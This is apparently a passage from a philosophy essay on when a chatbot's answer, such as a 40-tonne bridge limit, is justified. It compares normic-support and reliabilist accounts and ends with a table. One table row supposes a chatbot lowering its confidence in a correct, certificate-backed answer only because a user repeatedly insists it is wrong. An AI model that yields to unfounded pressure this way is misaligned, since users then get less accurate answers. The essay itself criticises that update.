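The case of Bridge 12 changes if the chatbot retrieves the bridge's certificate, which gives a limit of 40 tonnes. If the real limit is lower, someone must have made a mistake or the certificate is out of date. The chatbot gives the same answer as before, but its evidence now normically supports that answer. Calculating the limit from the bridge's measurements could have the same effect.

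The chatbot must also base its answer on the certificate. Otherwise it is like the neighbour who read three inspection reports and never put them together. The engineer can test this by changing the figure on the certificate to 30 tonnes and seeing whether the answer changes. A report that 99% of such bridges can carry 40 tonnes adds little, because it is still a statistic. Asking the chatbot again also adds little, because it may just repeat its mistake.

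### The system and its user

Even if a thermometer believes nothing, someone who reads it can be justified in believing that the room is warm. So we have to assess a user's justification separately from the system's. If the chatbot has read the certificate but shows the engineer only "40 tonnes", it has evidence that she lacks. If the chatbot guessed and she then looked up the certificate herself, only she would have that evidence.

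*Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* considers users who know little about a system except that it did well in tests, and treats the system's output as testimony. Testimony from a person usually provides normic support, but if the engineer knows that chatbots sometimes invent figures for no particular reason, a bare answer may support only the belief that the limit is probably 40 tonnes.

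Reliabilists are more permissive. They hold that a belief is justified if the process that produced it yields a high enough proportion of true beliefs. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán defends a version of this view for algorithms, as an alternative to views that require an explanation of the algorithm's internal mechanisms. On such a view, a police officer could be justified in believing a facial recognition match without understanding how the system works.

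But the officer still has to decide which outputs to count. Suppose the system is right 99.9% of the time overall but only 90% of the time with photographs taken at night. If her photograph was taken at night, the 90% figure is more relevant. *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* argues for measuring reliability over small ranges like this.

She must also decide what to do. Holm argues that people should allocate a loan or a medical examination only if they are justified in believing that the recipient qualifies for it. Enoch and colleagues object by asking whether we would choose for our children a legal system that convicts people only on evidence of the right kind or one that relies on statistics but convicts fewer innocent people. They would choose the second.

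Holm also finds it hard to accept that hospitals should never rely on automated eye screening, and so allows that other benefits can outweigh the lack of a justified belief. Alternatively, the hospital may need to believe only that a patient's risk is low, rather than that he is healthy, before it sends him home for a year. The score can justify that belief about his risk.

### Two verdicts on "40 tonnes"

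Suppose a chatbot answers that Bridge 12's weight limit is 40 tonnes, and the only other possible limits are 30 and 20 tonnes. In the table, we apply both accounts to this answer in three situations. We assume that normic support is enough for justification on Smith's account, and that the threshold on Leitgeb's account is as low as his theory allows.

| Basis for the answer | Credences in 40, 30 and 20 tonnes | Leitgeb permits belief in 40? | Smith permits belief in 40? |
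|---|---|---|---|
| Most bridges of this type can carry 40 tonnes | 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | yes | no |
| The bridge's certificate | 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | yes | yes |
| The certificate, after a user has repeatedly called it wrong without giving a reason | 0.45, 0.35, 0.20 | no | yes |

The first two rows differ only in the evidence, which Leitgeb's theory doesn't treat separately from the credences. In the third, the chatbot has lowered its credence for no good reason. Leitgeb can criticise this update, but on his theory the new credences allow the chatbot to believe only that the limit is either 40 or 30 tonnes. On Smith's account, the certificate still justifies believing that the limit is 40 tonnes, provided that the user's insistence is worthless as evidence.

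To find out whether the chatbot believes that the limit is 40 tonnes, the engineer could ask it to plan routes for a 35-tonne lorry without mentioning the limit. If it treats Bridge 12 as open to the lorry in both of the first two situations, and uses the figure in the same way in its other reasoning, we have equally good grounds for attributing the belief in both. Smith would still say that only the second belief was justified.
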